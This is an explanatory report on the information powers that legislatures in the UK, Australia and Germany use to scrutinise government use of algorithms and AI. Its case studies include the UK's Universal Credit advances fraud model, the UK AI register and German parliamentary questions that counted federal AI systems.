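# Legislative information-gathering powers as a check on government use of AI

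## The powers legislatures have to get information from governments

Legislatures have formal powers to make governments account for what they do. Members can question ministers, committees can call witnesses, and a chamber can vote to make the government hand over papers. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, defines parliamentary control as the process by which a parliament monitors the executive and influences its decisions and actions. Parliament exercises some of that control before the government acts, by amending the law that gives an agency its authority. The rest comes afterwards and depends on finding out what the agency did.

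That second part has become harder as agencies have begun to use software to decide whom to pay, check and accuse. A tax office can run an algorithm for years without any statute mentioning it. Bouwmeester argues that several benefit scandals lasted so long partly because scrutiny by parliaments and courts was weak. He cites the American state of Michigan, where an automated system wrongly accused 34,000 people of unemployment fraud and officials demanded repayments of up to $187,000.

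The powers range in legal force from one member's question to an inquiry that hears witnesses under oath. Stronger powers generally require more votes to use, and governments usually control the votes.

### Written questions

A written question is one that a legislator sends to a minister in writing and that receives a published answer. Any British MP can ask one without winning a vote, so it is a minority power, meaning an information power that one member or an opposition group can use alone. The *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024), a handbook for civil servants from the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons, sets out the rules. A department should answer an ordinary question within five working days, and an answer that takes more than ten counts as late. An MP who wants a faster reply can name the day it is due, for up to five questions a day. A department that cannot meet the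 date must send a holding answer, a stock paragraph promising a reply later. The government aims to answer 85% of questions on time, according to the House of Commons Procedure Committee.

Other parliaments set tighter limits on members' written questions. *Written Parliamentary Questions* (Hansard Society, 2026) lists limits of four a month in Germany, two a week in Norway and four open at any one time in Canada. German opposition parties can ask more through the Kleine Anfrage ("minor inquiry"), a list of questions that a parliamentary group, or five per cent of the members of the Bundestag, sends to the government. The government has 14 days to reply, though it can ask for more time.

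Opposition members use written questions the most. British MPs asked an average of 604 per sitting day in the second half of 2025, about double the average for 2010 to 2024. Among members who asked any in that half-year, those from the governing Labour Party averaged 34 and the rest averaged 124. Ministers have started to complain about the cost. In the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Sir Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, put it at about £230 an answer, a 2012 estimate adjusted for inflation. He doubted that it was worth spending that to find out which budget had paid for the cat flap at 10 Downing Street. Sir Gavin Williamson, a member of the committee, pointed out that he could get the same fact with a freedom-of-information request, and that an MP should not have worse access than anyone else.

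A question must concern something a minister is responsible for. The Commons office that vets questions can rule out those about council spending or operational police matters, even though councils and police forces both buy algorithms. A department may also decline to answer if answering would cost more than £850. It should still supply any information it has readily available and explain why it is withholding the rest.

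An MP who gets a poor answer can ask again or complain to the Procedure Committee but, unlike a citizen who makes a freedom-of-information request, cannot appeal to an outside body. A false answer is riskier for a minister than an empty one, because under the ministerial code, ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to offer to resign.

### Oral evidence to committees

Committees question ministers and officials in person, so a member can press for detail on the spot if an answer is vague. The committee as a whole decides what to investigate and whom to invite, usually with a few weeks' notice. Where the government has a majority, its own members have a large say in both decisions. House of Commons committees cannot summon ministers, who attend by convention.

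Officials are difficult witnesses because they take instructions from ministers. In 1975 the Australian Senate summoned public servants to explain the government's negotiations for overseas loans. The Parliament of Australia's *Public interest immunity* reports that three ministers instructed the officials to refuse all but formal questions, even if the Senate rejected the ministers' claim that answers would harm the public interest. The four government senators on the Senate's Privileges Committee found the instructions lawful, while the three opposition senators argued that the Senate should decide whether the claim was valid. Parliament was dissolved that November before the Senate had considered the committee's report.

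Under a 2009 order, set out in the Australian Senate's *Public interest immunity claims*, an official who does not want to answer must state the ground for refusing and specify the harm that disclosure could cause. A senator can then have the matter referred to the minister, who must give the committee the same kind of statement and say whether the harm would arise even if the committee heard the evidence in private. Calling a document confidential or describing it as internal advice is not enough. If the committee finds the minister's reasons inadequate, it reports to the full Senate. The order sets no penalty for an inadequate refusal.

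### Orders for documents

A chamber makes an order for documents by voting to require the government to hand over papers. Some parliaments call this an order for returns or an order for production. The Westminster terms are "motion for a return" or humble address, according to the legal blog ObiterJ (2026).

The Legislative Council, the upper house of New South Wales, has the most developed procedure among the parliaments described here. According to the NSW Parliament's *About Orders for Papers*, any member may propose an order that names the papers, the agencies and the deadline, and the Council then votes on it. The state's Cabinet Office collects the documents and delivers them with an index. If the government claims that a document is privileged, Council members can still read it but the public cannot. A member who disputes the claim can send it to an independent legal arbiter, and the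 Council may consider the arbiter's view before it decides whether to publish the document.

Members use the procedure often. The Council agreed to 19 orders in three sitting weeks of May and June 2026, according to *In the House* (2026) on The House in Review, a blog about the Council's sittings. All of them came from members outside the governing Labor Party, and the deadlines ranged from about three to five weeks. The orders can pass without the government's support because it has no majority in the Council.

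The House of Commons uses the power less often. On 4 February 2026 it ordered papers concerning Lord Mandelson, a former cabinet minister. Labour, the governing party, had a large majority, so the order could not have passed if all the government's own MPs had opposed it. PoliticsHome reported that the government supplied 1,000 pages in two batches, one in March and one in June, almost four months after the vote. A late amendment sent papers that touched on national security to the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians with access to secret material. By May the government had referred more than 300 documents to the committee, according to *Lord Mandelson* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

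### Subpoenas and sworn inquiries

A subpoena is a legally binding demand from a committee for documents or testimony. Committees of the United States Congress rely on it most. The American constitution does not mention the power, but courts have inferred it from the task of making laws. Bar News' *The Sir Maurice Byers Lecture 2023* (2023) quotes an American court on the "implied power to subpoena witnesses or documents relevant to possible legislation". The majority party on a committee controls its subpoenas, usually through the chair, and each subpoena sets its own deadline. Members of the minority party mostly have to request information by letter. If an official defies a subpoena, the chamber can vote to hold that person in contempt, but the Justice Department, itself part of the executive, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, but the case may outlast the Congress that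 brought it.

In December 2025, New South Wales parliamentary committees lost their means of having absent witnesses arrested. Under a 1901 state law, the presiding officer of either house could certify that a witness had failed to appear without good reason, and a judge then had to issue a warrant for the witness's arrest and detention. The chief of staff to the state premier, a Mr Cullen, challenged the law and won. LSJ's *Cullen*, an article in a lawyers' magazine, explains that the law gave the judge no discretion, and the Court of Appeal held that a state may not conscript its judges in a way that compromises their independence. The Broome Advertiser's *Premier's key advisor upends century-old witness law* reported that the ruling left the committees dependent on witnesses who come voluntarily.

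The Legislative Council has tried to close the gap by adding new witness rules to a government bill on drivers' demerit points. The lower house rejected the addition, and in June the Council insisted on it. The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, heard an appeal in *President of the Legislative Council of New South Wales v. Cullen* (2026) on 10 September 2026 and had listed no judgment as of 20 November.

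A sworn inquiry is a parliamentary investigation that combines these tools. It can compel documents and hear witnesses under oath, and a witness who lies risks prosecution. Inquiries take months and sometimes years. Most parliaments need a majority to start one, but Article 44 of Germany's constitution obliges the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry when a quarter of its members demand it, so a large enough opposition can force an inquiry. Australia's royal commissions have similar powers to compel evidence, but the government appoints them, and Parliament can only press it to do so.

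### Reasons for refusing

Lawyers class most refusals to release information as public interest immunity, a government's claim that releasing it would harm the public interest. Governments cite the same few grounds repeatedly.

The oldest and firmest ground for withholding papers is cabinet confidentiality. Ministers need to argue in private and then defend the result together, so papers that would reveal the argument stay closed. The difficult cases are reports and data that officials prepared for some other purpose and that later went to cabinet. In March 2026 the New South Wales upper house ordered the government to produce the Sackar review, a report on the criminal law against inciting hatred. The government replied that it held no relevant documents, because it considered the review Cabinet-in-confidence and therefore outside the order. The Parliament of Victoria's *Production of documents*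 (2026) records a more informative reply to the upper house in that neighbouring state. The Victorian government withheld a paper in full under executive privilege, but it tabled a schedule listing the one document it was withholding, so members at least knew what they were not getting. In 2021 the Australian Senate resolved to reject cabinet confidentiality as a ground for withholding papers of the "National Cabinet", a forum in which the prime minister meets the heads of the state governments.

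Governments keep legal advice confidential, arguing that lawyers will not be frank if their opinions may become public. Legal advice about an automated system is often the most important document, because it can show whether anyone warned ministers that the system was unlawful.

National security concerns usually change who sees a document, as with the 300 papers that went to the Intelligence and Security Committee. Commercial secrecy comes up whenever an agency has bought its software from a company. The Australian Senate will consider a claim of commercial confidentiality only if a minister makes it and states the basis for it, including any commercial harm that disclosure could cause. Some governments also protect officials' opinions so that civil servants can disagree in writing. Dutch ministries long withheld such opinions as "personal policy views".

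"Not held centrally" is a different kind of answer, because the department doesn't claim that releasing the information would cause harm. It says that nobody has gathered the information in one place, and often that gathering it would cost too much. When an MP asked in November 2025 how many named-day questions each department had answered late, Campbell replied that the information was "not held by the Government" and pointed to the Procedure Committee's figures, which are published after each session (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2025). If a government gives this kind of answer when asked which algorithms it uses, it probably has no working AI register, the published list of algorithmic or AI systems that some public bodies keep.

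From 1942, British judges treated a minister's certificate that a document should be withheld as conclusive, but in 1968 they began to weigh it against the needs of justice. The Australian High Court went further in *Sankey v Whitlam* (1978), holding that the judge should inspect the disputed papers and decide. Parliaments have not found an equivalent arbiter. An Australian parliamentary committee considered the idea in 1984 and concluded that neither side would accept a third party's ruling on such a political matter. In 1994 a senator proposed that the Federal Court decide these disputes, but the Senate's Privileges Committee recommended against it. The Senate insists that it has the final say on immunity claims, but the government keeps the document, and the Parliament of Australia describes the usual consequence as a "political penalty".

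### Sanctions, and the New South Wales rulings

Political penalties can include a censure motion, bad press or a minister's suspension from the chamber. Governments can tolerate all of these, and Australian governments now obey a smaller share of Senate orders than they used to. New South Wales is the best test of how much a firmer legal basis helps, because its courts have ruled on the legislature's power to get information.

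In 1996 Michael Egan, the state treasurer and a member of the Legislative Council, followed a cabinet decision and refused to produce papers that the Council had ordered. The Council suspended him for the rest of the sitting day. He went to court, and the High Court of Australia decided the case in *Egan v Willis* (1998). According to *Egan v Willis & Cahill* (Griffith, 1999), the judges held by five to one that the Council may require a minister who sits in it to produce state papers, and may act against a minister who obstructs it. They reasoned that a chamber has whatever powers are reasonably necessary for its functions, which include scrutinising the executive as well as passing laws.

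That judgment did not deal with immunity claims. In *Egan v Chadwick* in June 1999, all three judges of the state's Court of Appeal agreed that the power covers documents subject to legal privilege or public interest immunity, but they divided over cabinet papers (Griffith 1999, *Egan v Chadwick and Other Recent Developments*). Justice Priestley placed no limit on the power. Justice Meagher exempted cabinet documents generally. Chief Justice Spigelman exempted documents that directly or indirectly reveal what cabinet discussed, and left open the status of papers that officials had prepared for submission to cabinet.

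The rulings are hard to apply to other legislatures. The Australian Senate's *Egan v Willis and Cahill* points out that the New South Wales houses had to argue from necessity because, unlike every other Australian house, they have no constitutional or statutory provision that sets out their powers.

The rulings have not ended defiance in New South Wales either. In early May 2026 the Council voted 20 to 17 to suspend Penny Sharpe, the government's leader in the chamber, for seven days over papers about an incident at Parliament House. Later that month it suspended her for another 14 days, her fourth suspension of the year, although she had tabled redacted legal advice in support of the government's position. The Council then suspended her deputy, John Graham, for the rest of a sitting day over the Sackar review, The House in Review reported. A week later the government had still not produced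 the review. Amanda Cohn, the Greens member seeking it, gave up on suspensions and won a vote for an independent legal opinion on whether the government could withhold it. The Council passed two censure motions in September and imposed another suspension for contempt in October.

These are about the heaviest penalties that any of the chambers described here now imposes on ministers, and several rounds of them failed to produce the review. The government as a whole decided to withhold it, but the penalties fell on two ministers, who missed some sitting days. The legal power does seem to work in routine cases, where agencies send indexes and boxes of documents because they know that the Council can insist.

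### Three kinds of system

The documents a legislator should request depend on which systems the agency uses, and "AI" is too broad to be a useful search term.

A fixed calculation rule, such as the one used in Australia's Robodebt scheme, applies the same arithmetic to everyone. Robodebt compared past welfare payments with tax returns, flagged discrepancies and raised debts automatically. According to Bouwmeester, about 470,000 people received wrongful demands. Such a rule is short, and anyone who obtains it can check the arithmetic. The remaining question is whether the law allows the calculation. If asked, a department using such a rule can also truthfully say that it uses no artificial intelligence.

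Reading the formula helps less with a risk-scoring model, which ranks people or cases by their estimated likelihood of error or fraud to choose whom to check. The Dutch tax authority used one for childcare benefits, as part of an anti-fraud policy that wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters. To examine such a model, a legislator needs the list of indicators, the data behind them, the score that triggers a check, and the error rates for different groups of people. The agency may never have measured those error rates, and staff who act on a score may not know what produced it.

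A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Officials may use it as a chatbot that drafts and summarises, or as an AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. Its developer did not build it for one government task, so a legislature has no list of indicators to request. Press officers and benefits investigators can use the same model, and its behaviour can change when the supplier updates it or an official rewrites its instructions. The useful records to request are the instructions, logs of what the system did, test results and the contract, some of which the supplier may hold.

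### How to compare the cases

Auditors can inspect an agency's files on their own authority, citizens can file freedom-of-information requests and appeal refusals, courts can order disclosure in a dispute, and journalists can publish what insiders leak. None of these requires a legislator to act, and several of the facts in the six cases came out in these ways.

Five questions help to separate what the legislative powers achieved from what came out in other ways:

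1. Did the power show that the system existed? A bare admission counts, even without the name of the supplier.
2. Did it show how the system worked? This takes the rule, the indicators or the instructions. A statement that a human makes the final decision is not enough.
3. Did it show whom the system harmed, in numbers and by group?
4. Did it show who decided to use the system, and what advice they had at the time?
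5. Did the system change as a result? This is the hardest to establish, because by the time a government drops a system it has often faced lawsuits and newspaper stories as well as questions in parliament.

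## The United Kingdom: the same question put to many departments

On 13 July 2023 ministers across Whitehall received the same written question, which asked what "(a) algorithmic and (b) other automated decision making systems" their departments used and for what purposes. Their replies are a good test of the weakest information power because the departments differ greatly in how much they automate. One department's reply can also be compared with the systems it was using at the time, because freedom-of-information requests later revealed details of them.

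### The answers of July 2023

The table compares eleven replies, from the Attorney General's Office, the Cabinet Office and the departments for business, defence, education, the environment, health, justice, science, transport, and work and pensions. The second column gives each written question's number in Parliament's official record.

| Department | Question | Systems or uses it identified | How it limited the answer |
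|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General's Office | 194004 | None | Said it used no such systems |
| Business | 194006 | AI tools that analyse large datasets, none named | Humans make all final decisions |
| Cabinet Office | 194005 | None | "Not appropriate" to comment on specific systems |
| Defence | 194022 | Five broad purposes, no systems | None given |
| Education | 194009 | Chatbots, text readers, rules for routing letters, reporting robots | Information on automated decisions "not centrally held" |
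| Environment | 194011 | Algorithms for mapping land use | No profiling of individuals |
| Health | 194018 | None | Covered only staff and internal analysis |
| Justice | 194023 | Tools that assess the risk posed by offenders | Work still at "early stages" |
| Science | 194014 | None | None "as the primary source of judgement" |
| Transport | 194015 | An online list of its important models | No automated decisions by AI systems in development |
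| Work and pensions | 194016 | A list in an earlier answer, number 187258 | No AI "for automated decision making" |

Five departments identified particular systems or kinds of system, two of them by pointing to lists elsewhere. The business and defence departments described their uses of AI so broadly that an MP could not have asked a follow-up question about any one system. Only the Attorney General's Office gave a flat denial.

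Much of the difference comes from the phrase "automated decision making", which has a narrow meaning in British data protection law. Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection regulation, deals with decisions based solely on automated processing. A risk-scoring model that passes the riskiest claims to an official can fall outside that definition, because the official takes the decision. Mims Davies, answering for work and pensions, used the legal sense when she referred to the earlier list of services covered by Article 22(1) and said that the department "does not use Artificial Intelligence for automated decision making". By then the department had been using a machine-learning model for 14 months to score applications for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Her answer was defensible under the legal definition, but an MP who relied on it would probably have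 concluded that no such model existed.

Some ministers narrowed the question themselves. George Freeman's answer for the science department used the phrase "the primary source of judgement", which does not rule out systems that officials treat as a secondary source. Will Quince's denial for the health department covered only systems used on its staff or for internal analysis, although the question was not limited to those. Alex Burghart, for the Cabinet Office, called the terms too broad and declined to comment on specific systems. He did not say what harm an answer could do, which the Australian Senate's 2009 order would have required him to do.

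The education department's answer is the oddest of the eleven. Nick Gibb said that information on automated decisions was not centrally held, and then described chatbots, text readers and software that produces management reports. The department evidently knew a good deal about its software but had no list of the systems that met the narrower definition.

The business, transport and education departments all stressed that people make the decisions. How reassuring that is depends on how much those people do. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* (2025) cites the benefits department's risk assessment of a tool that suggests medical matches to staff who handle a sickness benefit. In it, the department acknowledged that the human decision could become meaningless if staff simply accepted the suggestion.

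That summer, members of the House of Lords asked a better question. They asked departments how many systems they used, even partially, to make decisions affecting people's legal rights or entitlements, and how many of those had published assessments of their effects on equality and data protection. The words "even partially" would have covered the Universal Credit model. The benefits department had already responded to a version of this question in June by referring to its earlier list. The Cabinet Office referred to its July refusal, and the housing department to its own July answer. The justice and transport departments in effect answered "none". Justice said that none of the systems it had mentioned decided anyone's legal rights, and transport said that its systems worked only with aggregate data. The Home Office, which decides visa and asylum claims, said that it kept no specific record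 of all such systems.

An MP can learn more by leaving the word "decision" out of the question. In September 2025 an MP asked the environment department for what purposes it had used AI in the past year, and its answer of 8 October included habitat maps and peatland restoration. But a department can answer such an open question with only the projects it is proudest of. To learn about the others, an MP probably has to ask about systems that score, rank or flag people, and specify that the answer should include those whose output an official reviews.

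### The register and the missing total

The government's AI register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, could make many of these questions unnecessary. Public bodies publish a standard record for each tool, covering how it works, how people oversee it and what risks it carries. The register has a wider scope than Article 22 because it covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly, which can include tools where an official makes the final decision.

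Few public bodies used the standard at first. In June 2023 a peer counted six records and asked how many tools were missing. In February 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for all departments, and for arm's-length bodies (agencies at some distance from ministers) that serve or deal directly with the public. Even then, when an MP asked in March 2024 about ten pilots at the Incubator for AI, a government team, Burghart promised register entries only for projects that got past "alpha", the early prototype stage.

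Ministers have given inconsistent figures for the size of the register. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a science minister, reported 14 new records in *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2025), a letter to a fellow peer about the bill. On 14 July 2025 Feryal Clark put the total at "over 70" in her answer to question 65074. On 28 November Ian Murray, answering question 92407, put it at "over 36". Neither minister explained how they reached their figure. Clark was counting records from government and the wider public sector, and Murray may have counted fewer bodies or used an old number. If Clark was right and nobody has withdrawn records since, the register has more than 70 entries, but the parliamentary answers do not establish the exact current number.

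They also do not establish how many tools should be on it. In June 2023 the Cabinet Office said that information on departments' use of AI to make automated decisions was "not centrally held". That November the science department said that each public body identified its own uses of AI and that the department did not track them. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) helps to explain why. The auditors found that work to make the public sector a model user of AI had no clear accountabilities, no implementation plan and no measures of progress. A cross-government group meant to deliver the AI strategy had closed in March 2022, and a new board took over oversight only in October 2023.

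The most direct attempt to get a total came on 28 January 2026, in question 109123. The MP asked the science department how many AI-enabled tools were in live use across central government, which policy areas its AI Exemplars Programme covered, what level of human oversight applied to AI-assisted decisions, and how the government enforced the register. Murray replied on 24 February:

- He gave no number of tools. The number was growing, he said, but there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism" that counted them all.
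- He named the policy areas of the exemplar projects, which range from healthcare and education to probation, planning and border control.
- He specified no level of human oversight, and referred instead to the government's guidance on responsible use.
- He explained that the register is a policy requirement with no statute behind it, and that the government enforces it through controls on spending. A team seeking money for a tool within the register's scope must commit to publishing a record before it gets the funds.

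The last point is the most informative because it shows where enforcement is likely to fail. The control takes effect when a team asks for money, so it has little effect on systems that are already running or that staff build within an existing budget. It also secures a promise to publish, but the answer mentions no check on whether the record appears. Murray could not give a total because nobody had required departments to report, which was an administrative choice. The German government has given its parliament counts of AI systems in answer to repeated questions.

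The NHS Federated Data Platform connects hospital and other health service data so that staff can, for example, plan operating theatre time and discharge patients sooner. In May 2026 an MP asked whether its algorithms and predictive systems were subject to independent scrutiny for bias and opaque decisions. In its answer of 4 June (question 3731 in UK Parliament's official record), the health department said that 168 NHS trusts and 24 clusters of regional health boards had signed up. It named two bodies that it described as independent reviewers, but did not say how many algorithms the platform ran, what they predicted or what the reviewers had found. It added that no live product involved automated decision-making, the same wording that had concealed the Universal Credit model three years earlier. Register entries for the platform's AI were still only planned, more than two years after the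 register became compulsory.

In July 2026 the MP Andy McDonald asked the culture department whether it maintained a public register or internal inventory of automated decision-making systems, and sent the Cabinet Office related questions about its legal authority for automated decisions. The questions were still unanswered later that month, according to Beyond the Vote's *The Westminster lens*, a site that tracks MPs' questions. Asking whether an inventory exists is a good tactic because a reply that the information is "not centrally held" would answer the question.

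### The Universal Credit advances model

New claimants of Universal Credit can wait up to six weeks for their first payment. Many ask for an advance, a loan that the department recovers from later payments. Before the pandemic, staff dealt with these applicants face to face. When that stopped, the department came to suspect that many applications were fraudulent, and in May 2022 it brought in a model to score applications.

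The model is a supervised classifier, which learns from past cases whose outcomes are known. The department's own staff built it and trained it on earlier advance claims to estimate how likely a new application is to be fraudulent or wrong. Applications with high scores go to a caseworker, who either approves the payment or asks the applicant for more information. Caseworkers also receive a random sample of applications that did not score as high risk, without being told which ones they are. Without this sample, the department would find fraud only among the applications the model flagged, and would have no good estimate of what the model was missing or how often it was wrong.

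Most of this description comes from freedom-of-information responses that Currie and Spring, two University of Edinburgh researchers, collected and compared in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (2025). They also traced what the department had disclosed elsewhere, which shows roughly how each fact became public.

In its annual accounts for 2021–22, the department disclosed for the first time that it was using risk models. The disclosure was brief, but outsiders learned from it that there was something to request. Most of the requests over the next few months concerned these models.

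In July 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits the department's accounts, reported that the department was testing four more models. It also reported that the department had carried out a fairness analysis before launching the advances model and had found "some evidence of bias toward older claimants in some of the models". The auditors wrote that this bias was to be expected because fraudsters often claim to be over 25 to get a higher payment.

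**Parliament.** Written answers added little about the model. In October 2023 the MP Matthew Offord asked about the potential impact of AI in the welfare system, and Davies replied that appropriate safeguards were always in place. The Committee of Public Accounts, the Commons committee that examines spending, had the auditors' reports to work from and learned more. In November 2022 it disclosed that the department had tried to evaluate the effects of its data analytics on protected groups, but that the results were inconclusive and unpublished. A year later the committee recommended that the department consider how many legitimate claims its models delayed or reduced, and whether this affected some groups more than others. In 2025 it criticised the department for not giving the House a fairness assessment from 2024. By then a member of the public had obtained an assessment dated February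 2024, which may be the same document.

Questions worked better when they asked for something that the department had to record anyway. In January 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told the Commons about 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, whose benefits the department had suspended while its Risk Review Team examined their claims. The answer to a written question later that year gave a total of 177,638 suspended claims, of which 7,221 had been reinstated. The team used data matching, which compares claimants' details with other organisations' records, and not the advances model, but the written answers about that model contained no similar count of people affected. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, quotes figures that Andrew Western, a later minister in the department, gave Parliament: 58 automations deployed, 38 of them active, and 44.46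 million claims handled. These figures do not show which of the automations, if any, scored people for risk.

Currie and Spring examined 51 freedom-of-information requests about fraud detection that people had sent to the department from 2018 onwards through WhatDoTheyKnow, a public website. The department answered seven in full and 24 in part, refused 16, and said that it did not hold the information for the other four. The requests still produced 44 internal documents, which identified the four further models. These look for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing and undeclared capital.

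In four cases the department released documents only after the requester had complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator for data protection and freedom of information. One of these requests took 14 months. The department completed its fairness analysis of the advances model in February 2024, twice refused requests for that kind of analysis, and then gave the document to another requester in August.

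Davies's answer to Offord revealed little, but somebody quoted it in a request for the documents behind the safeguards she had described. The department first replied that the information was already public. After a complaint to the regulator, it released five data protection assessments, including one for each of the four new models. A minister's assurance gives the public something specific to ask for, and here the requester obtained the documents by using a right of appeal that MPs lack.

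The department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, which announces a July 2025 report by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. The regulator, the ICO, ran an inquiry into algorithms in welfare and social care. When somebody asked for the records, it released some findings but withheld its letter to the department.

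### What the department found about bias

The fairness analysis of February 2024 is the strongest evidence of harm. According to Currie and Spring, it showed bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and was the only bias audit the department released in the seven years they studied. Big Brother Watch, using internal documents, reported statistically significant disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness, both in the advances model and in some of the pilots. It said the model had profiled around one million people in the previous year.

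That million measures how widely the model is used. Big Brother Watch's announcement does not give the size of the gap for any group. With so many applications, even a small gap could be "statistically significant", which means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. To judge the harm, an MP would need to know how often the model wrongly flags honest applicants in each group, and how much longer those people wait for their money. A delay of a few days could matter to someone who has asked for a loan to cover bills until their first payment.

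It is also unclear what would count as fair. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* records that the department promised to publish its fairness analyses in its accounts for 2023–24. The legal charity objected that the department would not explain how it would conclude that a system was non-discriminatory. Without that explanation, the department could publish a disparity and call it acceptable, and a committee would have no agreed standard to hold it to.

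### Would detail help fraudsters?

When the department refuses requests, it usually cites Section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. It argues that fraudsters would use the information to get round its checks. The argument has some force, because in 2019 the department found people sharing advice on social media about how to commit advances fraud. If they knew which answers raised an applicant's score, they could presumably share that too.

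Amnesty International replies, in Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*, that risk profiles often rely on characteristics such as race or disability, which nobody can change in order to cheat. This is only partly convincing, because people can lie about some characteristics, and the auditors' report had explained the age bias by saying that fraudsters do so.

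The critics' better argument is that much of what the department withholds would be of little use to a fraudster. The department has refused to release the model's error rate, and Big Brother Watch complains that it has treated even the programming languages as too sensitive to disclose. Learning that the model wrongly flags one nationality more often than another would not help an applicant get a false claim approved. The department also weakened its case by giving one requester a kind of fairness analysis that it had refused to others.

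Some of the critics' demands go too far. In *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns*, Public Law Project asks for each tool's name, owner, developer, purpose and risks, along with any impact assessments, and a department could safely publish most of that. It also asks for a working copy of the tool, but anyone with a copy could test invented applications on it until one got a low score. Auditors could instead examine a working copy in private and publish its error rates by group.

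The register would be the obvious place for the safer details, and Currie and Spring recommend it. In March 2025 a Commons committee debated a clause that would have added the register to a bill on benefit fraud. Western, speaking for the department, said he supported the register but thought the clause unnecessary. Four months later Big Brother Watch accused the department of refusing to meet its existing obligations to publish details of its algorithms.

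## Germany and Austria: repeated questions that count AI systems

Like the British government, the German government has not stated how many AI systems it uses, but since January 2022 it has given the Bundestag numbered lists that anyone can count. The Left, a small opposition party, obtained the lists by asking almost the same question every year or two. Each answer follows roughly the same format as the last, so readers can see what agencies have added and what they have stopped disclosing.

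### How a Kleine Anfrage works

A Kleine Anfrage needs no vote and rests on section 104 of the Bundestag's rules of procedure, which entitles members to information on "specifically designated areas", according to the FDP-Fraktion's *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz bei der Beantwortung von Kleinen Anfragen* (2021). That paper is itself a Kleine Anfrage, in which the liberal Free Democrats asked about using AI to answer such questions. The government took 28 days to answer the Left's long AI questions in 2023 and 2024, and 32 days in 2025, instead of the usual 14.

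In Germany, one ministry collects the material and replies for the whole government, whereas each British department wrote its own answer. The research ministry did this for the Left's questions until 2024, and the new digital ministry took over in 2025. The Bundestag publishes the reply as a numbered paper that includes the text of the questions, so readers can easily see which ones the government avoided. Long tables appear in online-only annexes.

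The government can also mark part of an answer "for official use only", a low grade of secrecy, and leave it with the Bundestag's secretariat for authorised people to read. More sensitive papers can go to the Bundestag's secure document office. If the government considers even that too risky, it refuses to answer. A parliamentary group can then challenge the refusal in the Federal Constitutional Court, a remedy British MPs don't have.

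### Counting the systems

Anke Domscheit-Berg led the Left's questioning until 2024, and Sonja Lemke took over after the 2025 election. In every round the Left asked about each system's purpose, supplier, training data and risk assessment. The party also added questions over time, and the first item on its list grew from four parts in 2022 to 17 in 2025. The table draws on the federal government's answers of January 2022 and May 2023, the supplement to the May 2023 answer (Bundesregierung 2023), the 2024 list (Bundesregierung 2024) and the 2025 answer (Bundesregierung 2025).

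| Answer | Paper | Systems listed | Added to the question | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 20/430 | At least 86 | (first round) | Domestic intelligence; two criminal police systems |
| May 2023 | 20/6862 | Over 100 with the September supplement, by the Left's count | Evaluations, staff training, energy use | Police and intelligence, even in classified form |
| September 2023 | 20/8495 | 24, all police | (supplement) | Some details of the 24 |
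| July 2024 | 20/12191 | 212 | Copyright, pay of workers who help to train systems | Intelligence; police, beyond what the list gives |
| November 2025 | 21/2892 | No total | Discrimination, cheaper or safer alternatives, risk class under the EU's AI Act | Intelligence, police and defence, beyond what the answer gives |

The Left's summaries misdate two of these rounds. Its June 2024 question (Deutscher Bundestag, 2024) dated the finding of "over 100" systems to January 2023, but the answers it cited are from May and September of that year. *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung* (Lemke, Bünger and colleagues, 2025) dated the list of over 200 systems to January 2024, but the government sent it in July. Only the earliest figure, "over 80" in January 2022, has the right month, in the question printed by the Deutscher Bundestag (2023). The drafters probably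 copied the sentence from one question to the next and changed the year but not the month. The government's answers reprint the questioners' introductions, so the wrong dates also appear in official answers.

The totals are also imprecise because they count rows in a table. Row 198 of the 2024 list names the finance ministry and is otherwise empty. Other rows describe systems that agencies were still planning or developing, although the Left's summary describes all of the "over 200" as in use. The Federal Statistical Office listed its work on improving statistical production as one entry in 2023 and split the same work into two in 2024. The question also changed, covering "automated" processes in 2022, "partly automated" ones from 2023 and generative AI from 2024. The government's use of AI has almost certainly grown since 2022, but these figures cannot show that it grew two and a half times.

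Every answer also leaves out AI built into other products, such as firewalls. The government says it cannot list all of these components, which is reasonable, but the answers will omit more as suppliers add AI to ordinary office software.

### What the lists revealed

The wording of the German question made it hard for an agency to omit a risk-scoring model on the ground that an official made the final decision. The Left party asked about pattern recognition as well as decisions, and asked what kind of result each system produced, giving recommendations and risk assessments as examples. In Britain, the phrase "automated decision making" allowed the benefits department to leave out the model that scored applications for Universal Credit advances.

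The 2024 list contains several such models at the customs authority. One neural network weights the hits from a security risk analysis before staff deal with them, and another decides whether two records in that analysis belong to the same person. Other tools suggest which aircraft, ships or containers to inspect. Customs was also planning to score customs and tax declarations, so that low-risk ones could go through automatically and officials could focus on the rest. Its anti-money-laundering unit was piloting a model that estimates how likely a suspicious transaction report is to matter. The federal asylum office listed a tool that marks passages in interview transcripts that staff may have to pass to the security agencies.

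These entries are listed among many harmless ones. Government scientists were using AI to detect porpoises in underwater recordings, estimate the age of fish and recognise stress in chickens. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many systems affect people's rights, and a legislator has to read the individual entries.

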